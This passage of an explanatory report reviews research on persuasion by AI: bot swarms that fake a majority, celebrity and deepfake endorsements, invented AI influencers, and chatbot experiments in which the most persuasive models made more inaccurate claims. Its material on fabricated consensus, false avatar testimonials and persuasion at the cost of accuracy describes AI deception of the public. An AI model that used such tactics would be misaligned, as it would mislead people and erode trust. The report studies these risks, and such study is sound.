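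Several parts of such a swarm already exist. AI-generated deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, fake news outlets such as DC Weekly have operated for months, and language models have changed people's beliefs in experiments. A complete swarm that acts largely on its own and shifts public opinion through a false majority is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call it "an imminent development" and expect human operators to keep steering the agents in the near term. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay about the article, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst likewise write that they "foresee" swarms.

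Earlier campaigns give reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which language models could overcome. But the 70 percent figure also suggests that the posts reached few people, and writing more posts will not help much if almost nobody outside a small group sees them.

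A swarm's success may therefore depend less on how well its agents write than on whether they can join communities where people will listen to them. Agents might manage this by chatting about gardening for months before they mention an election. The experiment by Song and colleagues supports the idea that several agreeing agents can influence a person, but the researchers placed participants in a conversation with the agents. On a social network, the agents would first have to attract attention, competing with real people and other swarms.

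A swarm could also influence people who never see its posts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that developers may train later language models on the fabricated discussions, and that those models would then repeat the false consensus to their users. They also expect that people who can no longer tell whether ordinary accounts are real will turn instead to familiar names with large followings, such as celebrities and big brands.

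## Celebrity endorsement

Readers who distrust ordinary accounts may turn to famous names instead. Fame is a poor substitute for knowledge, but it can still persuade these readers, and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms.

Celebrities attract attention to a message because people notice a face they know and want to see what the celebrity is recommending. But their attention may stay on the celebrity, which Michael Platt, a Wharton School professor who has studied endorsements, called the "Vampire Effect" in an interview with Michigan Public (2024). In the razor experiment, the athletes made uninvolved students more likely to remember a razor advertisement but less likely to remember the brand.

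Celebrity endorsements can also work through liking. According to balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider developed in the 1940s, people want their likes and dislikes to fit together. A fan who admires a tennis champion but doubts the champion's favourite supplement can resolve the conflict by liking the supplement more or the champion less. A disliked celebrity should therefore put people off what they endorse, and Platt warns that political endorsements can backfire in this way.

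Endorsements may also transfer an image. In 1989 Grant McCracken proposed that the image a public figure builds over a career passes to the product, and from the product to the person who buys it. An elegant actor can make a watch seem elegant, and the buyer hopes to seem elegant too.

People can form a parasocial attachment, a one-sided sense of knowing someone they have met only through the media. A viewer who has watched an actor every week for years may treat the actor's recommendation almost like a friend's.

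None of these mechanisms requires the celebrity to know anything about the product, but many real endorsements also draw on knowledge or group loyalty.

### Fame mixed with knowledge or loyalty

An Olympic marathon runner who recommends a running shoe is famous and also knows more about shoes than most buyers. To separate the effects of fame and expertise, an experimenter could replace the champion with an unknown but equally experienced runner. Suppose 30 percent of readers want the shoe when the advertisement has no endorser, 36 percent when the unknown runner recommends it and 40 percent when the champion does. The runner's experience then accounts for 6 points and the champion's fame for another 4. Even the 6-point increase may be more than the endorsement justifies, since the manufacturer pays the runner and may supply a better pair than the one sold in shops.

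An actor who says that a vaccine is safe has no special knowledge of it, so the claim is close to a pure celebrity endorsement. An actor who gets the vaccine on camera shows a willingness to take it, but this is weak evidence of safety because the actor probably relied on the same doctors as everyone else. An actor may also tell people that the vaccine is free at their local clinic. Listeners can check that, and fame only helps the information reach more of them.

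When a politician endorses a bill, many voters will respond mainly to the politician's party, even if the politician knows the bill well. For a voter who shares the party's aims, the endorsement is reasonable evidence that the bill serves those aims, but weaker evidence that it will work. An experimenter could test for party influence by replacing the politician with an equally famous and well-informed one from a rival party. If the first party's voters then turn against the bill, they were responding to group loyalty rather than fame.

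### What real celebrities achieve

A 2017 meta-analysis combined 46 experiments (10,357 participants) that compared a real celebrity with no endorser or with another kind of endorser. Across all outcomes and comparisons, celebrities made almost no difference on average (0.04 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.17). Compared with no endorser, they improved attitudes towards the product by 0.24 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the celebrity at about the 59th percentile of those who saw no endorser. Celebrities had no average effect on awareness of the product or on intentions to buy it.

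Attitudes were 0.44 standard deviations less favourable after a celebrity endorsement than after a quality seal or an award. An invented award might therefore improve attitudes towards Velinoct more than a famous athlete's endorsement would, and a language model can write either claim.

Endorsements worked better when the celebrity suited the product, when the product was unfamiliar and when the celebrity was a man. Actors did better than models, musicians and television hosts. Celebrities who appeared with a product did better than those who openly recommended it, perhaps because an open recommendation reminds people that someone is trying to persuade them. The predicted effect on attitudes ranged from 0.90 for a well-matched male actor shown with an unfamiliar product to −0.96 for a poorly matched female model who openly recommended one.

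These extremes are much less certain than the averages because they come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The researchers knew of no experiment that had directly compared silent with open endorsements. Nearly all the experiments used print advertisements or something similar, and measured responses right after people saw them.

Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, tested celebrity influence on Indonesian Twitter in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 37 celebrities and nine organisations, with about 11 million followers between them, and got permission to post messages about vaccination from their accounts. The messages came from a bank of 550 that Indonesia's Ministry of Health had approved. The researchers randomised whether a celebrity's account posted a message directly or retweeted it from an ordinary user.

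The design exploited the fact that Twitter then showed the recipient of a retweet only who had written the message and who had just passed it on. Suppose a singer's fan retweets a message to friends. The friends see the singer's name if the singer's account wrote the message. If the account had instead retweeted it from a student, they see only the names of the student and the fan, and don't know the singer was involved.

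Messages that showed the celebrity's name received 72 percent more likes and retweets from these second-hand readers. But fans had chosen which messages to pass on, so the two groups of readers might have differed. To deal with this, the researchers had some participants' accounts retweet randomly selected messages. The effect was slightly larger in this much smaller sample, but no longer statistically significant.

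Citing a medical source made people about 27 percent less likely to retweet a message. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share messages partly to show that they can recognise good information, and that sharing a message with a visible source shows less of this ability. This explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that a celebrity and an authority cue do not always strengthen each other.

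Likes and retweets can rise without any change in belief, so the researchers phoned 2,441 followers partway through the campaign and compared people who had been randomly exposed to more or fewer of its messages. About 15 extra messages raised the share who had heard of the campaign's hashtag by about 1.6 percentage points, from 7.75 percent. The share who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines rose by about 2.5 points, from 57.5 percent. Both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and knowledge of three other topics did not improve.

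The survey detected no effect on whether people vaccinated their own children, although it could have missed a substantial one. People who had seen more messages reported more vaccinations among friends and neighbours, which could reflect more vaccination or just more conversation about it. General attitudes also had little room to improve, since 99 percent of those asked before the campaign already considered vaccination important and 94 percent considered it safe.

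The study's Twitter comparison isolates the effect of the celebrity's name on sharing, not on belief. The phone survey measures belief, but it tested the whole campaign, including its facts, so it cannot show how much the celebrities' names contributed.

### A famous name in AI-written text

Readers may trust an invented doctor such as Dr Malloway because they trust doctors generally. An invented celebrity such as Luca Ferrant has no existing fame to draw on. The words "tennis champion" may suggest success, and a reader who does not follow tennis may assume that other people know him, but no reader already likes him or feels attached to him. A seller who wants to use that liking or attachment needs a real celebrity, and a language model can put a real celebrity's name into any advertisement.

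The experiments on AI-written advertisements and restaurant posts did not test the effect of a celebrity's name, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured how much such a name adds to the persuasiveness of AI-written text. Geng and colleagues had language models cite high-status people, but the aim was to persuade other models.

The Indonesian study offers a template because its celebrities also put their names to words that others had written. A language model could write 40 advertisements for unfamiliar products, each in four versions: one without an endorser, one with an unknown person, one with a celebrity who suits the product and one with a celebrity who doesn't. The rest of the text would stay the same. Participants would first say which celebrities they know and like, then read one version, report what they believe about the product and decide whether to spend part of their payment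 on it. A control group would see no advertisement. Including human-written advertisements in the same four versions would show whether a famous name has a different effect in AI-written text.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in belief from 35 to 38 percent, at the usual significance level, it would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.03² ≈ 4,000

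people in each group. The researchers would also need the celebrities' permission, as the Indonesian team had, to avoid spreading false endorsements themselves.

How a message uses the celebrity's name probably matters too. In Indonesia, celebrities' direct followers gave about three times as many likes and retweets to messages that seemed to be in the celebrity's own words as to messages the celebrity had passed on from an ordinary user. A sentence reporting that a tennis champion uses Velinoct may therefore be less effective than a video in which the champion appears to say so.

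### Deepfaked celebrities

*Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure* (2026) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake advertisements similarly to the originals. In *Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information*, consumers recognised deepfake advertisements as synthetic only when there was a clear indication that they were. If fake endorsements work about as well as real ones, the meta-analysis suggests that they would modestly improve attitudes on average but not reliably change intentions to buy.

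Text can deceive people about as much as video. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, describes two experiments in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, with or without a photograph. But in *Face/Off*, which tested false memories of invented film remakes, 40 percent of participants "remembered" a remake of *The Shining* after a deepfake clip and 39 percent after a written description. These results do not contradict each other, because credibility and false memory are different measures. They suggest that a more vivid fake does not necessarily leave people with more false beliefs.

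The content of a video affects whether people spot the fake. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study in which 89 percent of people correctly identified as fake a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21 percent did so for a clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. Most celebrity endorsements are closer to the tax clip. Athletes and actors recommend products every day, so another recommendation gives viewers little reason for suspicion.

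Suspicion may not remove the effect either. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Those videos attacked their subjects, however, and an endorsement that viewers recognize as fake may not help a product.

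False endorsements spread widely during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024), Trump and others circulated AI-generated images on 18 August that appeared to show Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him. Swift later endorsed his opponent, Kamala Harris. By September, the nonprofit News Literacy Project had listed 70 posts with false celebrity endorsements or snubs in its database, according to Arab News' *Fake celebrity endorsements, snubs plague US presidential race* (2024). This evidence doesn't show whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

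A fake celebrity endorsement is often only the first step in an investment fraud. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, describes schemes in which an advertisement leads to a fake news article with celebrity endorsements and invented public comments. After victims leave their details, the fraudsters phone them, give them access to a fake trading platform and sometimes pay out small "profits" to build trust.

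ASIC's list of the most impersonated public figures includes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the mining magnate Gina Rinehart and several finance commentators and economists, but hardly any entertainers. These frauds seem to rely on authority as much as on fame, because people might sensibly consult a well-known finance journalist about an investment.

The official figures on such frauds measure different things. The US figures come from the FBI, as reported in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

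| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 19,400 online scams removed in Australia, 2025–26 | ASIC | Attempts at fraud of many kinds, most with no known link to a celebrity |
| A$7.4 million lost in Australia, 2025–26 | ASIC | Losses reported by victims of scams that used the most impersonated public figures, with or without AI |
| 22,364 complaints and $893 million lost in the United States, 2025 | PYMNTS | Complaints that mentioned AI, and the losses reported in them, whatever the type of fraud |

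Of these figures, the A$7.4 million comes closest to measuring losses from celebrity impersonation. It is much smaller than the A$837.7 million that Australians reported losing to investment scams in 2025, according to Capital Brief's *Australians reported nearly $2.2b in scam losses in 2025*. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the larger figure draws on more reporting services. The A$7.4 million also leaves out losses involving less frequently impersonated celebrities and losses that victims never reported.

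The $893 million figure is much less specific. It could include a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme that involved no deepfake, and it could leave out victims who never realised that a video was AI-generated.

The figures in the table don't measure persuasion, because none compares people who saw a fake celebrity with people who saw the same scheme without one. Large losses can also occur when the average effect is tiny. If a fake video reaches a million people and one in 10,000 sends the fraudsters A$10,000, they collect A$1 million from 100 victims. An experiment with a few hundred participants would probably find no effect, even though the fraud is profitable.

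### Invented influencers

A company can also invent an influencer, a virtual person with a name, a face and a social media account. If enough people follow the account, the character becomes famous in its own right, as cartoon mascots did long before AI. Until then, it can persuade through its appearance and manner, and by giving followers a sense of personal connection.

Human influencers are the baseline for judging invented ones. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments that compared influencers with other forms of endorsement, and found significant effects on both engagement and purchasing. An invented influencer might be expected to do worse because it has no life outside its posts.

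Research by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston suggests that people can feel connected to AI influencers. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports that participants knew the influencer was AI-generated but still judged her partly as they would a person, by whether they liked her, trusted her or felt that she understood them. They also considered whether she was useful, as they might with any other technology. People with more positive attitudes, more trust and a stronger sense of her usefulness reported more parasocial interaction, which was strongly associated with accepting AI influencers and intending to buy what they promoted.

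These associations do not show that the sense of connection caused the intention to buy. Someone who already wanted the product may have warmed to the influencer for that reason. The study also measured only immediate responses and stated intentions. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see the same recommendation from a human influencer, an avatar they know to be AI, an avatar they take for a person, or no named source, and then let them spend real money.

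Mundel recommends that brands use storytelling to make AI influencers credible, since a new one has no history that consumers can use to judge its recommendations. A human influencer's history is useful because it contains real experience, such as years of running or a long struggle with insomnia. If a company invents a history of insomnia for its avatar, consumers may come to trust the avatar, but they learn nothing from the story about whether the product works.

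### Testimonials from an avatar

MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a vice president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, who objects that an avatar can never have used a product or felt its benefits. A testimonial reports the speaker's own experience, so an avatar that says "I fell asleep faster with Velinoct" is making a false statement, even if the Velinoct capsule works.

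The same line is also false when a human actor who has never taken the capsule reads it from a script. But the actor could take Velinoct for a month, sleep better and then say the line truthfully, which an avatar can never do.

But if a real customer wrote the line and the advertisement discloses this, an actor or an avatar can read it without misleading anyone. The objection therefore rules out only testimonials that an avatar presents as its own. It doesn't apply to claims such as "Each capsule contains 200 mg of magnesium", which are true or false whoever makes them.

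How much a scripted testimonial misleads people depends on what they expect. Television viewers know that the delighted parent in a detergent advertisement is probably an actor. On social media, people usually expect influencers to speak for themselves, so the same script is likely to mislead more of them. If an avatar is clearly identified as AI, few people would believe that it has trouble sleeping. But participants in the Michigan State study knew that the influencer was AI and still responded to her socially, so a testimonial may persuade people even when they know it comes from an AI.

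Praise from an avatar or a scripted actor is no evidence that a product is good, because the script would praise the product either way. A human influencer who tries products and would lose followers by recommending useless ones has some reason to be selective, although payment from the seller weakens it. An avatar's owner has less to lose, because they can replace a discredited character with a new one.

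## Cues compared with facts and arguments

The Velinoct advertisement relies on cues because its only argument is weak. But a chatbot selling the capsule could cite sleep trials, explain what magnesium does in the body and answer as many objections as the customer raised. If facts and arguments account for most of the persuasion in such a conversation, a cue may add little.

### Facts against claims of agreement

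The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

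For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random:

- information: present many facts and pieces of evidence
- norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important people
- storytelling: share experiences and build a narrative
- moral reframing: connect the position to the person's own values
- deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing
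- debate: use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament
- mega: read descriptions of all these strategies and use any or none of them
- plain: simply be as persuasive as possible

The norms instruction asks for a consensus cue, which shades into authority or celebrity when the "important people" are experts or stars.

Models moved opinion by 8.34 points with the plain instruction and by 10.60 with the information instruction. The second-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.37 points, so the norms and mega instructions each gained at most that much. The mega instruction let models combine facts, stories and claims of agreement, but they persuaded people less than models that concentrated on facts. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

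The experiment did not compare facts alone with a cue alone, because a model given the norms instruction still argues, and a model given the plain instruction may mention a majority anyway. The result shows that telling a model to stress agreement adds little to what it already does. The norms strategy is also at a disadvantage on unpopular policies, because an honest model has no majority support to report. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the strategies as current AI carries them out.

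Other chatbot experiments had similar results. Appeals to social consensus were less persuasive than facts in the consumer conversations about meat and online shopping. In Google DeepMind's experiment, asking the model to use manipulative cues did not make it detectably more persuasive on public policy.

### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why the information instruction worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify the checkable claims in the conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38).

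Because the instructions were randomly assigned to models, differences between participants cannot explain this pattern. But a model that tells a story not only makes fewer claims than one that lists evidence, it also writes a different kind of text. The 0.30 points are therefore not the effect of adding one claim to an otherwise identical message.

Another part of the study suggests that the number of claims only partly explains the persuasion. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and then sent that reply. With two open models, this method added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point. The rest presumably came from better-chosen facts, better wording or something else.

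A checkable claim can also be a cue to expert consensus, as in "Nine in ten paediatricians support the ban." Counting checkable claims does not distinguish that sentence from a figure for hospital admissions. Some of the persuasive effect attributed to facts may therefore come from authority and consensus cues that the models presented as facts.

Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than not, but the information instruction lowered that share in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent with the information instruction and 78 percent with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding shares were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment and 72 and 82 percent in another.

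The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, or they may have helped to persuade. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction (by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance). They regard this as some evidence that the errors were a by-product. But the test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that invented most of its evidence might be more or less persuasive. As further evidence, they found across a wider set of conditions that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same.

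Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.80 points at first, and 3.17 points (36 percent) of that effect remained a month later. In a second set of conversations, 42 percent remained. A 200-word message by the same model had an effect of 6.05 points at first and 3.00 points after a month, and by then the conversations' initial advantage of nearly 3 points had almost disappeared. These figures pool the different strategies, so they don't show whether the effect of facts lasts longer than that of claims of agreement, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

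### When asking for facts does not help

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, got a different result with newer models. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered a US federal minimum wage of $15 and lower state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. The first experiment used the same information instruction as the British study.

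Overall, the information instruction did not make models more persuasive. On immigration, models given this instruction raised support for their side by 19.6 percentage points in the first experiment and 15.8 in the second, compared with 21.0 and 18.4 for models given a plain instruction. On the minimum wage, results for the two instructions differed by less than a percentage point in both experiments. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared with the British ones, because these are based on how many people changed sides and the British ones on movement along a scale.

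The results varied by model. The table shows the effect of each in percentage points, averaged over the two policies.

| Model | Information instruction | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 13.7 | 10.4 |
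| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that asking for facts helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger than the evidence for the help to the others. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, which is too much to attribute to chance, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.7 points, which chance could easily explain. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition, so an instruction to focus on facts may have displaced something that was already working.

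In an analysis of 4,790 conversations, one language model compared samples and proposed ten persuasion strategies, and another rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. Conversations with more named sources, evidence and numbers showed no clear sign of greater attitude change. Each extra point on that rating was associated with a difference of 0.007 points on a five-point attitude scale (95 percent interval −0.013 to 0.026). The corresponding figures were 0.379 for calls to action and −0.334 for openly challenging the person.

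Unlike the comparison of instructions, this analysis is only correlational. As in Google DeepMind's study, the models chose their tactics partly in response to the other person. For example, a chatbot might suggest calling a member of Congress to a participant who softens after two turns, but give one statistic after another to a participant who objects to everything. Calls to action would then accompany larger changes of mind than statistics would, even if the statistics had persuaded the second participant a little and the call to action had persuaded nobody. Chen and colleagues give the same warning.

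The rating also combined named sources with numbers. A named source is an authority cue, while a number is often part of an argument. Their effects could have cancelled out, so the near-zero result does not show that naming an expert has no effect.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland in which some chatbots were forbidden to use facts. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation with a chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence. The ban made no significant difference to vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either main candidate in Poland. Vote choice can miss smaller changes in opinion, since a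 person can warm to a candidate without switching.

Chen and colleagues object that forbidding facts may make a model worse in general. If a voter asks what a candidate would do about taxes and the chatbot cannot say, it will seem evasive. The drop from 7.2 to 2.5 points may therefore result from both the missing facts and the evasive answers.

### Whether conversation makes people think harder

Conversation might persuade by making people think more about the arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 3,681 people in the United States, one on immigration and one on what teachers may say about politics in class. Some participants read a single general message from GPT-4, and others read one tailored to their background and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued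 directly or asked them about their own reasons for changing their minds.

The treatments mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The conversations were meant to raise elaboration but did no better than the general message. The conversation about people's own reasons was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

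Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision. Their evidence is limited, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that more thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, so more thought need not increase agreement overall. In the razor experiment, the involved students liked the razor less on average than the uninvolved ones, because the weak arguments put them off. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments similar across conditions, so their experiments could not show whether people who conversed had become better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. They also point out that greater elaboration may require more motivation than a survey provides.

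Their result seems to conflict with the British experiments, where conversations were more persuasive than written messages by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. The amount of material may explain the difference. Conversations in the British experiments could introduce new facts at every turn, whereas Argyle and colleagues tried to vary the format without changing the core arguments. If so, the material a conversation adds matters more than the conversational format.

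### AI against expert humans

If volume matters this much, AI should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the conversations about policy, the researchers instructed the AI models to provide information.

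AI beat the ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while AI produced 294 in under a second. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what AI would have said in their place. They also slowed a version of the AI and shortened its replies to match a human's, and this version tied with the coached debaters.

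The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points for each claim removed. That is little more than half the rate in the earlier British experiments. The first dozen claims probably contribute more to the effect than the next two dozen. However, the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

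The results also count against a confident tone as a cue that explains AI's advantage over human persuaders. AI hedged less than the humans did, but it also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not reduce its advantage.

In a separate test, AI also changed behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to AI, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The kind of facts used may therefore matter more than the number of facts in getting people to act.

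### Whether many facts act as a cue

Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can hardly examine them all, and may simply conclude that anyone with so much to say must have a good case. The number of facts would then itself be a peripheral cue, which would partly explain why facts seemed more persuasive than other cues.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that convinces a particular person. The number of claims may also work as a cue in itself. They cannot distinguish among these explanations with their data.

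The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether individual claims persuade people or the impression of "many facts" does, because persuasion would level off either way. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of convincing a given reader. Twelve claims would then convince 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent of people, and 37 claims would convince 85 percent. The first 12 claims would add about 4 points each and the next 25 only about 1.6 each. If the impression persuades people, the gains would also shrink, since 37 claims hardly look more impressive than 30.

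In the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. This suggests that success doesn't depend on finding the right claim for each person. If people differed greatly in which facts convinced them, the personal information should have helped more, unless the model used it poorly.

Several results fit the cue explanation. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, explaining 89 percent of the variation between conditions compared with 75 percent. People also seemed unable to tell good information from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up, and false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. Similarly, most of the gain in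 trust from citations came from having any citation at all.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person can take the central route by weighing an argument without verifying it. Suppose a chatbot says that a smoking ban cut heart attacks by 40 percent in a city the participant has never visited. A careful participant will see that the claim is relevant and the figure is large, and may well change their mind. If the true figure is 4 percent, thinking harder will not reveal that. Someone who weighs every claim but cannot check any would therefore respond the same way to true and false claims, and so would someone who only counts the claims.

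Facts could also work as a cue by shaping readers' impression of the author. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed 4,829 Americans short political messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and, for two of the policies, messages by ordinary people as well. The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. In the study that included a question about authorship, about 94 percent of those who read the AI messages believed that a human had written them. Even so, readers thought the AI messages came from better-informed and more logical authors. The AI messages were more persuasive when readers thought that the author had used facts and logic.

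Readers may have been right to credit good reasoning. But they may also have agreed because the author sounded knowledgeable, in which case the facts would act as an authority cue even without a doctor's name attached. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that language models may be more persuasive through the central route and people through the peripheral route, but this is uncertain for the same reason. They base the suggestion on the texts, which tended to be more vivid when written by people and more analytical when written by AI. The studies they pooled almost never measured how people processed the messages, and an analytical text can persuade someone who barely reads it.

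The best evidence against the cue explanation is how long the effects lasted. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (14 percent of its original size) but was still detectable. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points (5 percent), which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because fast, long messages leave less time for critical thought and attitudes formed with little thought should fade sooner. However, both remaining effects are small and uncertain, and the evidence that attitudes based on cues must fade is fairly weak.

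Two other findings make it less likely that people were simply counting claims. Persuasion was more strongly linked to the number of claims than to the number of words, so people were not responding merely to length. Participants also spent a median of 14 minutes reading and writing replies, which is hard to do without giving the arguments some thought. Both explanations may be partly right, since a person could weigh the first few claims and treat the remaining thirty as a sign that the case is strong.

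Whether a long list of claims is evidence for a position depends on who supplies the claims. A human advocate usually finds it harder to list 20 relevant facts for a bad position than for a good one, so a long list is some evidence. If advocates can do this for 80 percent of sound positions and 20 percent of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. A language model can produce 20 plausible claims for almost any position, so the ratio is close to 1 and the list's length is almost no evidence.

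### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test this with a study modeled on the razor experiment, randomly varying the quality of the claims, the number of claims and the reader's involvement in the same study. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether uninvolved readers take a larger number of arguments as a sign of strength.

Suppose a language model writes messages supporting a new local tax, each making either 3 or 12 claims. The claims are either strong or weak, but all are true, so that differences in quality are not also differences in accuracy. Strong claims bear directly on the decision, such as what the tax would pay for, while weak ones barely matter, such as the colour of the form. A separate group of careful readers confirms beforehand that the claims differ in strength. The messages with 3 claims explain each one at greater length, so that all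 messages have the same number of words. Half of the participants learn that the tax may start next year where they live, and the other half that it may start in ten years in another country.

The informative result is the effect of going from 3 claims to 12. The figures below are invented to show the two patterns.

| How people use the claims | Effect of nine more strong claims | Effect of nine more weak claims |
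|---|---|---|
| They weigh each claim | +6 points | −1 point |
| They treat the number as a cue | +4 points | +4 points |

The elaboration likelihood model predicts the first pattern for involved participants and the second for uninvolved ones. If involved participants also moved by 4 points after nine more weak claims, the number of claims would be influencing even people with a reason to think about them.

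Another group could receive only the strongest claim for someone like them, chosen using earlier answers. If that claim changed their opinions as much as 12 strong claims did, long lists would work mainly by including the right claim. The researchers should also run the test in conversation, with a model that draws on the same fixed lists, because the findings about large numbers of claims come from conversations. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether opinions based on the number of claims fade faster.

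### People who scroll past

Nearly all the experiments that favour facts had unusually attentive participants. In 2025, the British researchers paid participants, required a short writing test and asked them to explain their opinion before the conversation began. In 2026, they excluded people who failed an engagement check. These steps improve the data, but they also raise elaboration, and cues should matter least relative to arguments when elaboration is high.

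Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only two seconds. That is long enough to notice a doctor's white coat, a famous face or "2 million people have switched", but not to follow an argument, so the cue may be the only part of the post that can persuade them. If the razor experiment had tested only students with a reason to care about the product, it would have suggested that celebrities do not matter.

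The cue's own effect could still be smaller in a feed than in a survey, because many people will not notice it. Argyle and colleagues expect that persuasive effects in general might shrink when other things compete for attention. The experiments on facts did not test the prediction that arguments weaken more than cues do.

A post with a fabricated endorsement can change more minds than conversations with an AI, even if it persuades a smaller share of people, because it can reach many more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey. Suppose a conversation changes the minds of 10% of the people who have it, and a post changes the minds of 0.1% of those who see it. If 1,000 people have the conversation and a million see the post, the conversations change 100 minds and the post changes 1,000.

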